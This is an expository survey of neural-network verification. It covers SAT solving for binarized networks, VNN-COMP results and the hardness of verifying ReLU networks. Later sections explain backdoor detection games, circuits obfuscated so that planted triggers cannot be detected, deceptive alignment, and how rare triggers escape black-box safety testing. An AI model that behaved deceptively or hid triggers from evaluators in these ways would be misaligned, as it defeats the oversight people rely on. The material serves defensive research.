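A binarized neuron is a threshold gate whose weights are each 1 or −1. As with the threshold gates above, proving that it never outputs 1 takes exponentially many queries, but anyone with the weights only has to check whether the threshold k is greater than the number of inputs n.

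### From a property to a formula

To check a whole network, the verifier writes one constraint per neuron and adds a condition that describes a failure. Any assignment that satisfies all of these includes an input that causes the failure, and if no such assignment exists, no input causes it.

Yang and colleagues study local robustness. They call a network robust at an input g if changing at most ε bits of g, where ε is a whole number, never changes the output. Robustness fails if some input agrees with g on at least n − ε bits but produces a different output. The agreement requirement is another cardinality constraint.

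This claim covers only part of the truth table, but that part can still be too large to test. A black-and-white image with 784 pixels has about 80 million variants with at most three changed pixels, and testing them all takes 80 seconds at a million queries per second. It has about 2.3 × 10^22 variants with at most ten changed pixels, and testing those at the same rate would take about 700 million years.

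To check a claim about all inputs, the verifier drops the condition on distance and compares the network's output with a specification's output. Someone must be able to write that specification as constraints.

### How a solver finds a failure or rules it out

A satisfiability solver searches for an assignment by trying values and working out their consequences. Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and four hidden neurons, each of which outputs 1 when at least one of its two terms is true:

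- h₁: x₁, x₂
- h₂: x₁, NOT x₂
- h₃: NOT x₁, x₂
- h₄: NOT x₁, NOT x₂

The output y is 1 when all four hidden neurons output 1, and y = 1 marks a failure. The solver proceeds as follows:

1. It sets y = 1, which forces all four hidden neurons to be 1.
2. Nothing else follows, so it tries x₁ = 1. Now h₃ requires x₂ = 1 and h₄ requires x₂ = 0. This is a contradiction, so the solver records that x₁ must be 0.
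3. With x₁ = 0, h₁ requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ requires x₂ = 0. This contradiction doesn't depend on any guess, so no input fails.

If we remove h₄ from the network, step 2 instead gives x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, which is a failing input.

In a large network, a contradiction often depends on only a few of the values tried so far. The solver then records a clause that excludes that combination for the rest of the search. One clause can rule out a huge number of inputs, whereas a query that finds no failure rules out only one. But the search isn't guaranteed to be short, because two-layer networks like this one can encode any satisfiability problem written as a list of clauses if neurons may ignore some of their inputs.

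Earlier tools translated every neuron into clauses, which could produce millions of variables and clauses for a network with a few hundred neurons. Jia and Rinard's solver MiniSatCS could handle thousands of neurons because it worked directly with the cardinality constraints, under which a neuron outputs 1 when at least k of its terms are true. Yang and colleagues' solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, does the same. For each neuron, it tracks how many terms are true and how many are undecided. If the neuron must output 1 and these two numbers add up to exactly k, every undecided term must be true. If they add up to less than k, there is a contradiction.

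### Proofs that a second program checks

A user can confirm a failing input by running the network on it. A result that no failing input exists is harder to trust because it depends on a long search by a complicated program. CryptoMiniSat-BNN therefore writes a proof, which lists the clauses it derived and the facts behind each one. A separate program checks every step, and Yang and colleagues formally verified that checker down to its machine code. Unlike the sum-check protocol, this method does not guarantee a short proof.

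They tested the solver on 960 robustness questions that Baluta and colleagues had published in 2019. In 125 of these, no failing input exists. With a limit of 500 seconds, three approaches gave the following results on those 125:

| Approach | Solved | Solved, with the proof checked |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons translated into clauses (CaDiCaL) | 77 | 77 |
| Neurons translated into linear inequalities (RoundingSat) | 123 | 67 |
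| Neurons kept as counts (CryptoMiniSat-BNN) | 125 | 124 |

CryptoMiniSat-BNN took 16 seconds on average to solve a question and write the proof. Without writing proofs, it solved each of the 960 questions within 75 seconds.

When Yang and colleagues ran the benchmark through the proof checker, they also found a fault in the solver itself. The solver negates a neuron's terms when the neuron has to output 0, but it failed to update its record of which terms it was watching, so some of its inferences were wrong. They report that ordinary testing would not easily have found this fault.

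### Estimating the number of failures

In 835 of the 960 questions a failing input does exist, so it is more informative to know how many there are. ApproxMC, an algorithm for approximate model counting, estimates this number with a satisfiability solver:

1. Add random XOR conditions on the input bits, as in the reduction that isolates a single solution of a circuit. Each condition removes about half of the failing inputs.
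2. Stop when so few failing inputs remain that the solver can list them all and prove that there are no others.
3. If m conditions leave r failing inputs, estimate the total as r × 2^m.

Suppose a million inputs fail. Fourteen conditions leave about 61 of them, which gives an estimate of 61 × 2^14 = 999,424 failing inputs. The number left varies by chance, so the algorithm repeats the procedure and takes the median estimate.

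If C is the true count and c the estimate, then

C/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)C

with probability at least 1 − δ. Yang and colleagues used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 with probability at least 80%. If there are no failures, or few enough to list at the start, the count is exact.

By the counting theorem, no feasible number of queries can reliably distinguish 0 failures from 2,001 on 128 input bits. If the solver finishes, the approximate counter returns 0 in the first case and, with probability at least 80%, at least 1,112 in the second. But the permitted error grows with the count, so the counter does not estimate large counts to within a fixed M. For a million failures, an estimate of 1.8 million is still acceptable.

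A second program can check these estimates too. The certificate lists the failing inputs that remain after step 2, and the checker requires a proof that there are no others. The checker cannot confirm that the XOR conditions were chosen at random, so the user has to trust the source of the random bits.

With a limit of 5,000 seconds, the counter produced an estimate for 832 of the 960 questions, and the checker confirmed 827. The version that translates neurons into clauses produced 663 estimates, but its checker confirmed only 41. The translation adds a huge number of variables, and the certificate has to record a value for each one. Yang and colleagues report an average speed-up of 218 times over this version, but that average can cover at most the 41 questions that both methods completed. Exact counting was harder. On clause inputs, the exact counter Ganak finished 424 questions, while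 ApproxMC finished 770.

### Why ordinary ReLU networks are hard

In an ordinary ReLU network, weights and activations are real numbers. If we fix whether the weighted sum in each unit is positive or negative, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming can quickly decide whether that case contains a failure. But a network with 300 units has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, such cases.

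Verifiers avoid most of these cases by calculating bounds. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the network outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each unit is at most 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is too weak to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. If the verifier splits the range at x = 0, then in each half one unit is 0 and the other is at most 1, so the output is at most 1, which proves the claim. Splitting the range and bounding each part is called branch and bound. The leading tools for ordinary networks all calculate bounds on a graphics processor and split only where the bounds are too weak.

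Some networks will still defeat them unless P equals NP. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given conditions on inputs and outputs is NP-complete. It is in NP because a list of which units are active reduces the question to linear programming. To see why it is NP-hard, take a clause such as x₁ OR (NOT x₂) OR x₃. The unit

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

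outputs 1 on 010, the only Boolean input that violates the clause, and 0 on the other seven. A further unit for each variable can exclude fractions, because xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1 when xᵢ lies between them. An input that makes the sum of all these terms zero is therefore a solution of the satisfiability problem.

Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in the original proof in 2021 and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and very simple conditions. Approximation can also be hard. In 2018, Weng and colleagues studied the smallest input change that alters a ReLU network's classification, measuring size as the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs. They showed that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate this size to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. These results concern the worst case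 and do not show that trained networks are equally hard to verify.

### What current verifiers can do

The annual VNN-COMP competition tests verifiers on many kinds of networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving that the property holds in 1,982 cases and finding counterexamples in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

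The results differ greatly between benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Questions | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 12 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 |
| Image classifiers (CORA benchmark) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 152 |
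| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The image generators include some of the largest networks, but only five numbers vary in their inputs, and the best tools solved nearly every question about them. The tools have improved much on the collision-avoidance questions, which originally took between seconds and days, with some runs never finishing. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

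The tools still fail to answer other questions. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It timed out on 2,994, about 5% overall and 14% for the worst network. The competition included a benchmark of 60 of these questions, with the harder ones over-represented, and the best tool solved 38.

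### Wrong verdicts

Yang and colleagues point out that tools have repeatedly given wrong verdicts in these competitions. In 2026 the organizers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate had 955, but its developer attributes its poor performance partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Such errors are easy to catch by running the network on the reported counterexample.

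A false claim that a property holds is much harder to catch. The organizers usually don't know the right answer, so they count such a claim as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If every tool misses the failure, the false claim earns full points, so the recorded errors are likely an undercount. Two benchmarks address this problem. One encodes satisfiability problems with known answers as ReLU networks, and the other contains counterexamples deliberately hidden from standard search methods.

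One of the competitors, SobolBox, is a black-box tester. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if no output within the extremes it found would violate it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 1,122 of these reports as correct. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, they counted 382 of them as wrong.

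The tolerance was introduced because rounding could make the same counterexample violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. In borderline cases, the verdict therefore depends on the hardware as well as the weights. Binarized networks avoid this problem because their arithmetic uses only whole numbers. In 2025, Yang and colleagues knew of no fully verified proof checker for verifiers of ordinary networks. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

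### Robustness over all images

Most of the image questions in the competition concern small changes to a single image. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) tried to cover every possible image in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*. Every nontrivial classifier would fail a requirement that small changes never alter the classification, because some images are close to the boundary between two classes. They therefore consider only images that the network classifies with enough confidence, measured as the gap between the score of the chosen class and the highest other score. Their verifier, VHAGaR, looks for the smallest confidence δ above which a given kind of change never alters the class.

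VHAGaR expresses the question as an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and it tightens upper and lower bounds on δ until they meet or time runs out. If the change causes the network to misclassify an image, δ must exceed the network's confidence on that image, which gives a lower bound. An upper bound requires reasoning about all images.

In one test, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen blackened a 3 × 3 square in the middle of images of handwritten digits to see when the network could misclassify a 2 as a 3. VHAGaR found the exact δ within its three-hour limit. Sampling gave a lower bound of about a third of the true value, so a tester who relied on it would have thought the network safe at confidence levels where it can still fail. Across all experiments, VHAGaR's lower bound was 9.2 times as high as the bound from sampling a dataset and 25.6 times as high as the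 bound from random images. The average gap between its upper and lower bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, an earlier verifier.

"Every possible image" includes meaningless noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept this because nobody has a formal description of the meaningful images. A guarantee over all images also covers the meaningful ones, but the δ it requires may be higher than necessary for meaningful images alone.

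Global robustness involves comparing two runs of the same network, and the competition's standard format for properties could not express such comparisons. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version released in 2026 can express them. Four of that year's benchmarks, with 200 questions in total, were available only in the new format.

### Language models and formal specifications

The largest network in the 2026 competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of the questions about it allow only one pixel to change. The binarized networks, which classify traffic signs, have up to 1.8 million parameters. Transformers are harder to verify because attention involves more complicated functions than ReLU. The designers of one benchmark reduced its two image-classifying transformers to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, a millionth of the size of a language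 model with 70 billion parameters.

A verifier also needs a formula that describes failure. We can write one for "the model adds any two 20-digit numbers correctly", but nobody has one for "the model never gives dangerous medical advice".

The competition's benchmark on sentences is an example of a partial substitute. Its designers started with questions addressed to a chatbot, generated rewordings of each, and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. For each question, they found the smallest box containing all its versions. The verifier must prove that a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof covers infinitely many points, including many that may not correspond to any sentence. But a rewording that the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model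 that produces the numbers.

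## Detecting a change at a single input

Verifiers try to prove or refute a claim about all inputs before anyone uses the system. When that is too hard, an operator can run the system and judge each input as it arrives. The operator then doesn't have to search 2^n inputs for a failure, because an attacker has to supply the input that causes it.

Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some planted changes to a model cannot be detected by any efficient tester, even one who can read the weights. Their proofs concern a tester who is not given a particular input to check. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study what a tester can do when given the suspicious input.

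### The game

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, define a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker picks a function f from a known class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance draws an input x*, the trigger, from that distribution.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, picks an altered function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but the two may disagree with probability at most ε on a random input from the distribution.
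4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender gets a full description of the function and can draw more random inputs, and must say which case it is.

The defender never sees the two functions side by side and does not know what f was supposed to compute. Guessing wins half the time. A class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

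In the class of point functions on 64 bits, each function outputs 1 on exactly one input. The attacker starts with the point function for some input a, and inputs are drawn uniformly at random. Unless x* equals a, the only point function that disagrees with the original on x* is the one for x* itself. The defender therefore flags an input whenever the function outputs 1 on it. An unaltered function outputs 1 on a random input with probability 2^−64, so this strategy almost never fails. It takes one evaluation, whereas a learner may need 2^64 − 1 queries to find the point.

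This is possible because the attacker must pick f before seeing x*. If they could pick f afterwards, they could let f be the point function for x* and f* the point function for some other random input, so f* would lack the exception that f has at x*. In both cases the defender would receive a random point function and an unrelated random input, and no strategy could beat guessing. An attacker who could choose the trigger x* freely would have the same advantage, since they could take any two functions that differ on one input and use either as the original.

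### Comparing the answer with a prediction

An altered circuit need not give itself away by outputting 1. But the defender can try to predict what f would have answered and compare. Suppose the class contains all circuits with at most 10,000 gates on 64 bits, inputs are uniformly random, and f* differs from f only on the trigger. The defender can proceed as follows:

1. Run the received circuit on 22 million random inputs and record the answers.
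2. Go through all circuits with at most 10,000 gates in a fixed order, and take the first one that fits every answer.
3. Flag the arriving input if this circuit and the received one disagree on it.

The sample almost certainly misses the trigger, so its answers match f's. The finite-class bound then implies that the fitted circuit almost certainly agrees with f on at least 99% of inputs. Since the trigger is random and did not affect which circuit was fitted, the prediction equals f(x*) with probability about 99%. When it does, the defender flags the input because the received circuit gives the opposite answer. False alarms occur on about 1% of ordinary inputs. The fixed order matters because f* also fits the sample, and a defender who used the received circuit to make predictions would never flag anything.

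This defender uses the circuit only as a black box. About 22 million queries are enough to judge an arriving input, although certifying that no input fails takes 2^63 queries. The two results are compatible because the defender only has to succeed for most positions of the trigger. Even after judging a thousand ordinary inputs correctly, the defender does not know whether the circuit has a trigger. Computing time limits the method, since its second step may go through as many as 2^306,000 circuits.

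### VC dimension and voting

For a defender with unlimited time, the number of functions in a class matters less than the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For example, functions that output 1 on a single interval of numbers and 0 elsewhere can label two inputs in all four ways, but they cannot give three inputs, in increasing order, the labels 1, 0, 1. Their VC dimension is therefore 2, although there are about 2^127 such intervals of 64-bit numbers.

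For circuits with at most 10,000 gates on 64 bits, the VC dimension lies between 16,384 and about 306,000. The lower bound holds because about 7,000 gates are enough to compute any function of the first 14 bits, which take 2^14 = 16,384 values. The upper bound follows from counting, since labelling d inputs in every way takes 2^d different functions and circuits of this size compute at most about 2^306,000.

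Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension d, the best achievable confidence lies between

1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2,

except that it never falls below 1/2. Defence therefore works if ε is far below 1/d and fails once ε reaches about 1/d.

The winning strategy is again to predict f's answer, but the altered function may now differ from f on many inputs, and a large sample would include some of them. The defender therefore uses small samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs, each of which contains a changed input with probability at most 1/5. That is too high for a single prediction, so the defender repeats the procedure with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. With 2,000 votes, the probability that changed inputs affect a quarter or more of the votes is below 0.005%.

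Voting does not remove the other source of error, which is that the trigger may be hard to predict even from clean samples. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed in 1994 that a suitable predictor given m − 1 examples errs with probability at most d/m. Christiano and colleagues use this to bound the defender's overall chance of losing by 3d/m, apart from the small term for spoiled votes. With m just above 1/(5ε), this gives the figure of 15dε. Christiano and colleagues adapted the voting argument from work by Hanneke and colleagues on poisoned training data.

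Defence fails at larger ε because the attacker can choose d inputs that the class can label in every way, make them equally likely and label them at random. Reversing the trigger's label produces another random labelling, so the defender can only guess. For the circuits above, an attacker who restricts the inputs to 16,384 suitable ones can defeat every defender by changing the answer on one of them.

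### Defenders with limited time

Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can reach any desired confidence once ε is small enough. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled inputs to find a function that, with high probability, agrees with the original on nearly all inputs, whatever their distribution. A defender can run this algorithm instead of searching through all candidates, so every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable.

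For a single threshold gate, for example, linear programming can find weights that fit any set of the gate's answers. There are fewer than 2^4,096 threshold functions on 64 bits, so by the finite-class bound, answers on about 285,000 random inputs are enough for 99% accuracy. A defender can therefore judge arriving inputs with little computation. However, a defender limited to queries would need 2^63 of them to confirm that a threshold gate never outputs 1.

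The converse fails, at least in a model where everyone can consult an enormous random table. Take 2^n functions that each read their answers from a different part of the table. With overwhelming probability, any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid alteration and a defender who accepts everything wins. But these functions cannot be learned efficiently. A learner that runs for 1.5^n steps can output fewer than 2^(1.5^n) different functions, and almost certainly none of those is close to any function in the class.

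This example is a little unsatisfying because the attacker cannot do anything. Christiano and colleagues fix this by letting each function make an exception at one input, written openly in its description. The attacker can now change one answer, and the defender only has to check whether the input it receives is the exception. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that short programs whose outputs only look random could replace the table, but they have not proved it. They also do not know of a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

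### Following the path through a decision tree

For decision trees, the defender does not need learning. It follows the arriving input through the tree and flags it if the leaf it reaches receives at most a fraction δ/s of all inputs, where s is the number of leaves. The defender can calculate this fraction from the path, because a fraction 2^−k of all inputs follow a path that reads k different bits. Since the tree has only s leaves, this rule flags at most a fraction δ of random inputs.

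Suppose the path of the trigger x* reads k bits in f and k* bits in f*. Then f and f* disagree on every input that matches x* on all these bits. At least a 2^−(k + k*) fraction of all inputs match, and this fraction cannot exceed ε, so at least one path must be long. The trigger is random with respect to f, so its path in f is probably short. In that case its path in f* must be long, and the defender sees that path.

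With s = 200 and δ = 0.01, the defender flags every input whose path reads at least 15 different bits. The defender then wins with probability at least 99% if ε is below 2.5 × 10^−9. Suppose the attacker changes f's output on a single 64-bit input, the trigger. If the trigger's path in f reads at most 14 bits, its path in f* must read at least 50. The check takes no longer than evaluating the tree once. But the proof relies on uniformly random inputs. Under other distributions, many ordinary inputs might follow long paths and be flagged.

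One might try the same idea on formulas, and flag an input when some gate receives a combination of values that is rare for random inputs. Thomas Read found formulas that defeat this test. On four bits, his formula is

(((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂) OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃,

which computes x₃ AND x₄ on every input except 1110. The version for n bits differs from a simple AND on one input in 2^n. Yet every gate in it receives each combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so nothing looks unusual when the trigger arrives. Rewriting the four-bit formula as

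(x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₃ AND x₄)

exposes the trigger, because in the n-bit version the first bracket is almost never 1. A defence for formulas may therefore have to rewrite them first.

### Circuits that resist reading

An attacker can rewrite circuits too. Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation is an efficient way to rewrite circuits so that no efficient observer can tell which of two circuits with the same truth table was the starting point. It is weaker than the obfuscation that Barak and colleagues proved impossible when they refuted a stronger form of the Black-Box Hypothesis, and Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed it from well-studied assumptions in 2021.

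In the proof, the original circuit's answers look random, so no efficient learner can predict them, and the obfuscation hides whether the attacker reversed one of them, even from someone who reads the circuit. A polynomial-time defender therefore does only negligibly better than guessing.

The table assumes that f* differs from f with exponentially small probability.

| Class | Defender with unlimited time | Polynomial-time defender |
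|---|---|---|
| All functions on n bits | can only guess | can only guess |
| Single threshold gates | wins almost always | wins by learning the gate |
| Small decision trees, uniform inputs | wins almost always | wins by following one path |
| Small circuits of logarithmic depth | wins almost always | unknown |
| Small circuits in general | wins almost always | barely better than guessing, under the two assumptions |

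Circuits of logarithmic depth have the same power as polynomial-size formulas. If computing discrete cube roots is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits. If they also turned out to be efficiently defendable, they would be the natural example that Christiano and colleagues are looking for.

### Help from an untrusted AI

A defender who lacks the time to search all small circuits might get help from a more powerful system. *Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI* (2025) studies this for distillation, in which one system learns to copy another. A trusted function g, such as a human judge, is too slow for everyday use, so an untrusted AI supplies a copy f. Before deployment, a human can query g, read f and question the AI. After deployment, the human can no longer query g and must decide, with the AI's help, whether to flag each input.

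One critical input, x*, is uniformly random and unknown to the human. If f and g differ on x*, the human must flag x*. If f equals g and the AI is always honest, the human may flag at most 1% of inputs. By the theorem, for circuits of any fixed polynomial size, a polynomial-time human can win this game with probability above 98% once n is large enough.

For functions with descriptions of n² bits, the human's strategy has three steps:

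1. Query g on n³ random inputs. Let B be the set of all candidate functions that fit the answers. By the finite-class bound, almost certainly every member of B is wrong on less than 1/n of inputs.
2. Ask the AI how many functions B contains, and make it prove the number in an interactive protocol (a more powerful relative of sum-check).
3. When an input x arrives, ask the AI to prove that more than 99% of B agree with f on x. Flag x if the AI fails to do so or has cheated in any protocol.

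If f is wrong on x*, nearly all members of B give g's answer there. The AI would then have to prove that a tiny part of B is almost all of B, and the protocol catches this false claim with high probability. In effect, the protocol uses the majority answer among the candidates in B, and the AI counts the answers.

This is consistent with the result on obfuscated circuits, because here the AI has unlimited computing power and the human has answers from the trusted function itself. A prover cannot convince a verifier who has only query access that a function never fails, but here the human needs a verdict on only one random input.

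The numbers in the proof are far from practical. The proof shows that at most 100/n of inputs are flagged by mistake. This bound falls to 1% only at n = 10,000, where the human needs a trillion answers from g.

Both g and f can be worst-case circuits, but x* has to be random. If the AI could choose x*, it could pick an input where g makes an exception and leave that exception out of f. The human's queries would almost certainly miss the exception, most of B would agree with f, and the human would accept the wrong answer. *Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI* lists removing the randomness requirement as an open problem, along with removing the AI's extremely hard computations and the need to consult it after deployment.

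### How closely trained networks fit the game

Christiano and colleagues intended their game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well when there are signs that it is in training and badly when those signs are missing. In the analogy, training plays the attacker's role.

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* examines how well this fits. The assumption about ε seems reasonable. If the good and the bad system disagreed on much more than 1/d of ordinary inputs, the disagreements would show up during training, and training would remove the bad behaviour. (This assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is roughly the VC dimension.)

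The random trigger fits a deceptive system less well, because such a system would misbehave on inputs that indicate the end of training, and those inputs are not chosen at random. The prediction strategy also becomes doubtful. It trains a fresh copy on the system's ordinary answers, but ordinary training produced the deceptive system, so the copy may be deceptive too.

ARC considers it very unlikely that training would produce anything as precise as a cryptographically obfuscated circuit. But most trained networks are already very hard for people to read, even though nobody tried to hide anything in them. A developer can record the whole training process, however, and this might make up for the difficulty, just as a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily detect the change in the obfuscated circuit.

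Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who influences training only through the labels of the training examples, a common way of planting triggers, cannot hide the triggers cryptographically. For the attack to work, the training procedure must learn from those labels the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can recover the rule by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no rule that both worked for the attacker and resisted recovery.

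The theorem does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which may be the hardest thing to obtain. If there is only one trigger, one such example solves the problem.

### Explanations instead of proofs

The decision-tree defence examines how the tree reaches its answer. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic and think they may carry over to trained networks better than learning does, but they have few examples of them. Formal proofs about large networks are difficult for a different reason, because they must bound every interaction between a network's parts, including accidental ones.

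ARC wants to use heuristic explanations instead. These treat the parts of a system as independent unless someone points out a connection between them. The result is an estimate, which may change when someone finds more connections.

For example, if an AND gate's two inputs are independent and each is 1 half the time, multiplying their probabilities gives an output of 1 a quarter of the time. Multiplying in the same way along a chain of 63 AND gates gives 2^−64, the exact failure rate of a point function on 64 bits. One pass through the circuit therefore finds a rate too small for sampling to detect in practice. For x AND (NOT x), however, the same method gives 1/4, while the true rate is 0 because the two wires always carry opposite values. An estimator that accounts for this dependence gets the correct rate. Unless satisfiability can be solved efficiently, no efficient estimator can distinguish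 zero failures from one for every circuit, so such estimates must be wrong for some circuits.

In 2025 ARC set out to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling allows (*Competing with sampling*). Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieve this for wide networks with random weights. Their method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate means, covariances and higher-order statistics of the units' values, layer by layer, without running the network on any input.

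On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greater for rarer events. On networks with polynomial activation functions, it provably needs less time than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, for small enough errors. These results are averages over random weights, so they give no guarantee for a network shaped by training or an attacker.

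In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, names two intended uses for explanations of trained networks: flagging inputs on which a model works in an unusual way, and estimating very small probabilities. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he doubts that ARC can decide what needs explaining. That "Obama" usually follows "Barack" is a fact about the training text, so an explanation has to take it as given. But if an explanation may also take it as given that the model always behaves well, it could miss deception.

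In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, ARC argues that an explanation may assume only facts about the data and must derive everything the network computes from them. It should also prefer simple facts, which counts against assuming "this model always behaves well", since that is about as complicated as the model itself. This makes it clearer what an explanation may assume, but it also makes the task more ambitious, as ARC acknowledges, and nobody has yet tested it on a large trained network.

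In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes ARC's programme as two bets. The first is that everything a network computes has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete.

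## Evaluating language models whose failures are rare in testing

Nobody can yet verify or fully explain a large language model, so evaluators mostly run it on a sample of prompts and grade the answers. After release, the model will receive far more prompts, possibly in a different mix. Either difference can make a failure that never appeared in testing occur regularly.

### A trigger that tests rarely reach

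*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies what happens when the distribution of inputs changes between testing and deployment. A model misbehaves on a set of inputs called triggers and acts exactly like a safe model on all other inputs. A random test input is a trigger with probability ε, and a random deployment input is a trigger with probability δ, which may be much larger. For example, a self-driving car's test data may contain almost no snow, while its owner drives through snow every day.

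Let the loss be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad an answer is, and let L be how much higher the average loss is on triggers than on other inputs. If the safe model's deployment risk, meaning its average loss in deployment, is R, then the deployment risk of the model with triggers is R + δL. The tester draws m random test inputs, sees the model's answers, and estimates its deployment risk.

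With probability (1 − ε)^m, the tests include no trigger. Both models then give the same answers, so the tester gives the same estimate for both. The true risks are δL apart, so the errors on the two models add up to at least δL. For at least one of the models, the expected error is therefore at least

(δL/2)(1 − ε)^m.

Srivastava's bound, (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, is half as large because the proof first uses the estimate to decide which model is present.

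Suppose triggers are one in a million test inputs but one in twenty deployed inputs, so ε = 10^−6 and δ = 0.05. With L = 1 and 100,000 tests, (1 − ε)^m is about 0.905. The expected error is then at least 0.011 by the published bound and at least 0.023 by the direct argument. A tester who ran no tests and always answered R + 0.025 would be off by 0.025 on either model, so 100,000 tests cannot reduce the worst-case error by as much as a tenth. By the 3/ε rule, the tester needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger.

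The whole difficulty comes from the gap between δ and ε. If triggers were as rare in deployment as in testing, the published bound would fall to about 2 × 10^−7, an error that would matter little to a tester who cares about average loss.

### Adaptive testers, secret keys and probes

Srivastava's paper is a single-author preprint, and its other results need more caution. One of them, on adaptive testers, draws the trigger set at random so that each input belongs to it with probability ε. However the tester chooses m queries, the probability that any of them hits a trigger is at most mε. The resulting bound is (εL/4)(1 − mε), only about 2 × 10^−7 with the numbers above. It is this small because, if the deployment distribution does not depend on the draw, deployed inputs are also triggers with probability ε on average. Srivastava points this out and concludes that a large gap between δ and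 ε requires someone in deployment to have privileged information.

The gap does not require cryptography, however. Suppose 5% of deployed inputs come from the trigger set, wherever it lies, and the tester does not know the deployment distribution. An adaptive tester's expected error is then at least (δL/2)(1 − mε), or about 0.0225, by the argument behind the failure-count theorem.

Cryptography shows how a deployer could find the triggers while an efficient tester could not. In the preprint's construction, each input has two parts, x and π, and the model misbehaves when f(π) = x, where f is a one-way function that is easy to invert with a secret key. A random pair of n-bit strings is a trigger with probability 2^−n. A deployer with the key can compute a matching π for any x, so every deployed input can be a trigger.

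As Srivastava states, the construction fails if the tester can compute f, because they can then pick any π and submit it with f(π). A tester with only black-box access may well be unable to compute f, but one who manages to read the description of f in the weights can.

The preprint also considers testers with white-box access, who use a probe, a program that reads the model's internal values and classifies each input as a trigger or not. Let γ be the share of triggers the probe classifies correctly, plus the share of other inputs it classifies correctly, minus 1. Srivastava argues that on the order of 1/(γ²r²) samples are enough to estimate the deployment risk to within r.

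This assumes that the tester knows the probe's accuracy and has samples from deployment. Measuring the accuracy requires known triggers, which the tester usually lacks. A tester who has deployment samples and can grade the model's answers doesn't need a probe, because the average loss on about 18,500 samples is within 0.01 of the true risk with 95% confidence.

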